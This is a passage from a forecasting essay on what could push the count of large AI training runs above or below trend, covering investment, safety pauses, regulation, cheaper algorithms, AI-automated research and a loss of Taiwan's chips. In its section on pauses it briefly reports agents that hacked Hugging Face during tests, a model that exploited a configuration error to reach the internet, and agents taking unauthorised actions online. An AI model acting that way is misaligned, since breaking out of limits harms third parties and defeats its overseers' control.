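The period since the projections came out looks much more like a surge than a collapse. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market flotation on record. That is 27 times the cost of a leading cluster in early 2025. A company with that much money can keep building for a while even if investors lose confidence, so forecasters would probably have a year or so after a crash before it visibly affected the largest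 training runs. A crash would affect smaller developers sooner.

### Pauses and rules

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training for safety reasons. Before then, projections of model counts had not needed to account for a leading developer doing so.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that involved executing code or using tools with internet access, then let workloads resume one at a time. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but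 on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Another pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

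Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also halted some reinforcement learning in the summer because its agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in tests. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large training run, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

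None of this has changed the count much. OpenAI's pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, which comes after the first training run, so they may have delayed releases but didn't remove any base model that Epoch would count. Anthropic's delay affects a new base model, but a model that begins training in January 2027 would not have been in the end-of-2026 count anyway, and it will miss the 2027 count only if its release slips by many months.

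Delays also have little effect on a long projection if growth resumes at the old rate. Suppose every developer stopped for six weeks and then resumed. With compute growing 4.6 times a year, the largest run on any later date would be about 16% smaller than without the pause, which is well within the error of most compute estimates. If growth instead fell permanently from 4.6 to 3 times a year, the largest run would be more than eight times smaller after five years.

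Some of the measures are meant to last. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during training and testing, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference. Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If new frontier models come out every six months, a 14-day wait takes up about 8% of the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up a third to a half. Such a rule would slow research more than training, since developers could still run their chips while they waited. Amodei has also called for governments to block training above certain levels of capability unless safety improves too, which could directly reduce the number of models near the frontier.

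*Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's delay, noting that nobody outside the company ever saw the original November date. It still argues that the schedule changed, because the share prospectus filed on 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even so, a forecaster can't distinguish a voluntary pause from an ordinary hold-up without trusting the developer.

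Legislation gives much more notice. In September, two American lawmakers introduced the first bill to pause AI development, which Semafor called largely symbolic.

Rules could also lower the count if developers kept their models just below a threshold, but there is little sign of this so far. GPT-5 was below 10^26 FLOP, but there were good commercial reasons for its size. OpenAI also released it after the United States had announced the withdrawal of one rule with that threshold and before California adopted another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks more suspicious because its estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is only 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, though a shortage of chips could also explain this. If many developers were avoiding the EU's threshold, there should be a gap just above it, yet Epoch's list has six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates are too rough, and mostly too old,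 to rule out avoidance. Its effect would probably be modest, because a developer that has to cut a model's compute by much more than half to escape a rule may prefer to comply.

### Training gets cheaper

Better algorithms allow developers to get the same result with less compute. Whether they then use less depends on how much more AI they want once it becomes cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If algorithms become E times as efficient and the elasticity is ε, the compute that developers use changes by a factor of

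E^(ε − 1)

After a threefold improvement, developers use about 0.6 times as much compute as before if the elasticity is 0.5, the same amount if it is 1, and 1.7 times as much if it is 1.5.

The elasticity is probably high for the leading developers because they are competing to have the best model and will spend any saving on a better one. Algorithms kept improving while frontier compute grew four to five times a year, so the trend already includes ordinary algorithmic progress. OpenAI's recent models are also consistent with a high elasticity. New techniques first let it train GPT-5 cheaply, and a year later it applied what it had learned to its largest run yet.

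A company that wants a model to sort insurance claims doesn't need the best one available, so it may respond to better algorithms by using less compute. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 will take about 1.2 × 10^24 in 2030. Better algorithms could therefore raise the count at 10^28 FLOP while lowering it at 10^26, which will be an ordinary size for a notable model by then. Epoch's method would miss this because it assumes that developers will spread compute over large and small models much as they have since 2010.

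New hardware provides more compute for the same money, so every run can be larger. Distributed training, in which developers spread a run over several data centres, would raise the limit on the largest run. It may soon be useful, because Epoch AI expects no data centre to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI also suggests that developers could use more clusters to compensate once training runs stop getting longer. Training across sites is less efficient, but it could let a company without a huge data centre compete.

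Forecasters usually get some warning of these changes. The new reasoning techniques appeared in September 2024, about eleven months before the release of GPT-5. A forecaster who followed the research closely could have guessed that initial training runs would matter less for a time, but probably not that OpenAI's flagship would use a sixth of its predecessor's compute.

### AI speeds up AI research

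If AI systems take over much of AI research, they could change every input at once, and there is some evidence that they have begun to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

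Anthropic measured its own code, and writing code is only part of research. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks at a single company. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. AI probably already makes researchers considerably faster but does not yet replace them.

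Faster research wouldn't necessarily lead to more large models, because it shortens the longest training run worth doing. If algorithms improved twice as fast, ninefold a year instead of threefold, and hardware improved 1.35-fold a year, the longest worthwhile run would fall from 8.6 months to just under five, according to the formula for the best length of a training run. Developers would have more reason to finish a run quickly and start again with better methods. That would tend to produce more models, each smaller than a longer run would have made it.

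Faster research also creates more ideas to test, and each test needs chips. This is why Dean expects training's share of compute to fall, which would lower counts at high thresholds. But AI that can do research would be very valuable, so investors might pay for far larger clusters. The count could be above or below the trend, depending on which effect is strongest. METR's reviews and the companies' own reports should give some warning, but if research doubles in speed every year or so, the warning time will soon be short.

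### War, disaster and Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips mostly in Taiwan, so a blockade, an invasion or a severe earthquake there could stop most of the world's supply of these chips. In Epoch AI's calculation, this would lower price-performance, because each dollar would buy fewer chips. Price-performance follows the same trend in all of Epoch AI's scenarios, so even the conservative one leaves out such a shock.

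The effect would depend heavily on the threshold. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, could in theory train almost 700 models with 10^26 FLOP each in the same 100 days. The chips' owners would want most of them for other work, and broken chips would be hard to replace, but the count at 10^26 could keep rising for years. A run of 10^28 FLOP needs nearly 3 million H100s in one place or closely linked. Without new chips, very few companies could assemble that many, and growth at the frontier would nearly stop.

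Judging by Horinger, Chinese factories couldn't easily replace Taiwan's supply. New factories elsewhere would take years to build. A war might follow months of rising tension, but an earthquake would come without warning. A fire or attack at a single data centre is much more likely than the loss of Taiwan but far less serious, since it would delay only one developer. Nothing in 2025 or 2026 tested how well the industry would cope with a major loss of supply.

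### Hasn't the trend survived worse?

Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, while developers moved from image-recognition networks to large language models and then to reasoning models. This suggests that a new method by itself is unlikely to end the trend. Earlier improvements in algorithms didn't end it. GPT-5 used a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, but Astra soon returned to a larger one. Growth also continued as new competitors came and went, and through the chip shortage during the pandemic.

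However, the record is less reassuring about money. If investment tripled every year, as Epoch estimates, a leading cluster that cost $3 billion at the start of 2025 would have cost about $12 million five years earlier. Many companies could pay that without raising money from investors. Spending on large runs has never collapsed during the trend, which now depends more heavily on outside finance than it ever has.

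Since 2010, the world has also not lost Taiwan's chip production, no law has forbidden training above a certain size or capability, and AI has not done most AI research. Leading developers had not paused training over safety before 2026, and the pauses so far have been short. Fifteen years without an event is weak evidence that it is very unlikely, because an event with an 18% chance of happening each year would still have a 5% chance of not happening in that time.

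The table lists the changes by what they would do to a projection.

| Change | Input it alters | Effect on the count | Likely warning | Evidence from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute goes to other uses | Investment in the largest run, or training's share of compute | Lower, mainly near the frontier | Almost none | GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, but Astra was larger |
| The number of leading developers changes | Models near the frontier, notable models per year | Lower with exits, usually higher with entrants | Some months | Few companies above 10^26 FLOP |
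| Investment collapses or surges | Investment, notable models per year | Lower or higher, mainly at 10^27 and above | About a year for the largest runs | A surge |
| Regulation or voluntary restraint | Notable models per year, models near the frontier, spread of sizes | Lower | Long for laws, none for pauses | Pauses of 11 days to several weeks, and one delay of at least six weeks |
| Training gets cheaper | Price-performance, spread of sizes | Possibly lower at 10^26, higher near the frontier | Up to a year | Large savings from post-training, followed by a larger run |
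| AI automates AI research | Potentially all of them | Unclear | Some, but shrinking | Faster progress at Anthropic, but no model at Epoch's employee standard |
| War, disaster or loss of Taiwan's chips | Price-performance | Lower, mainly near the frontier | None to some months | No such shock |
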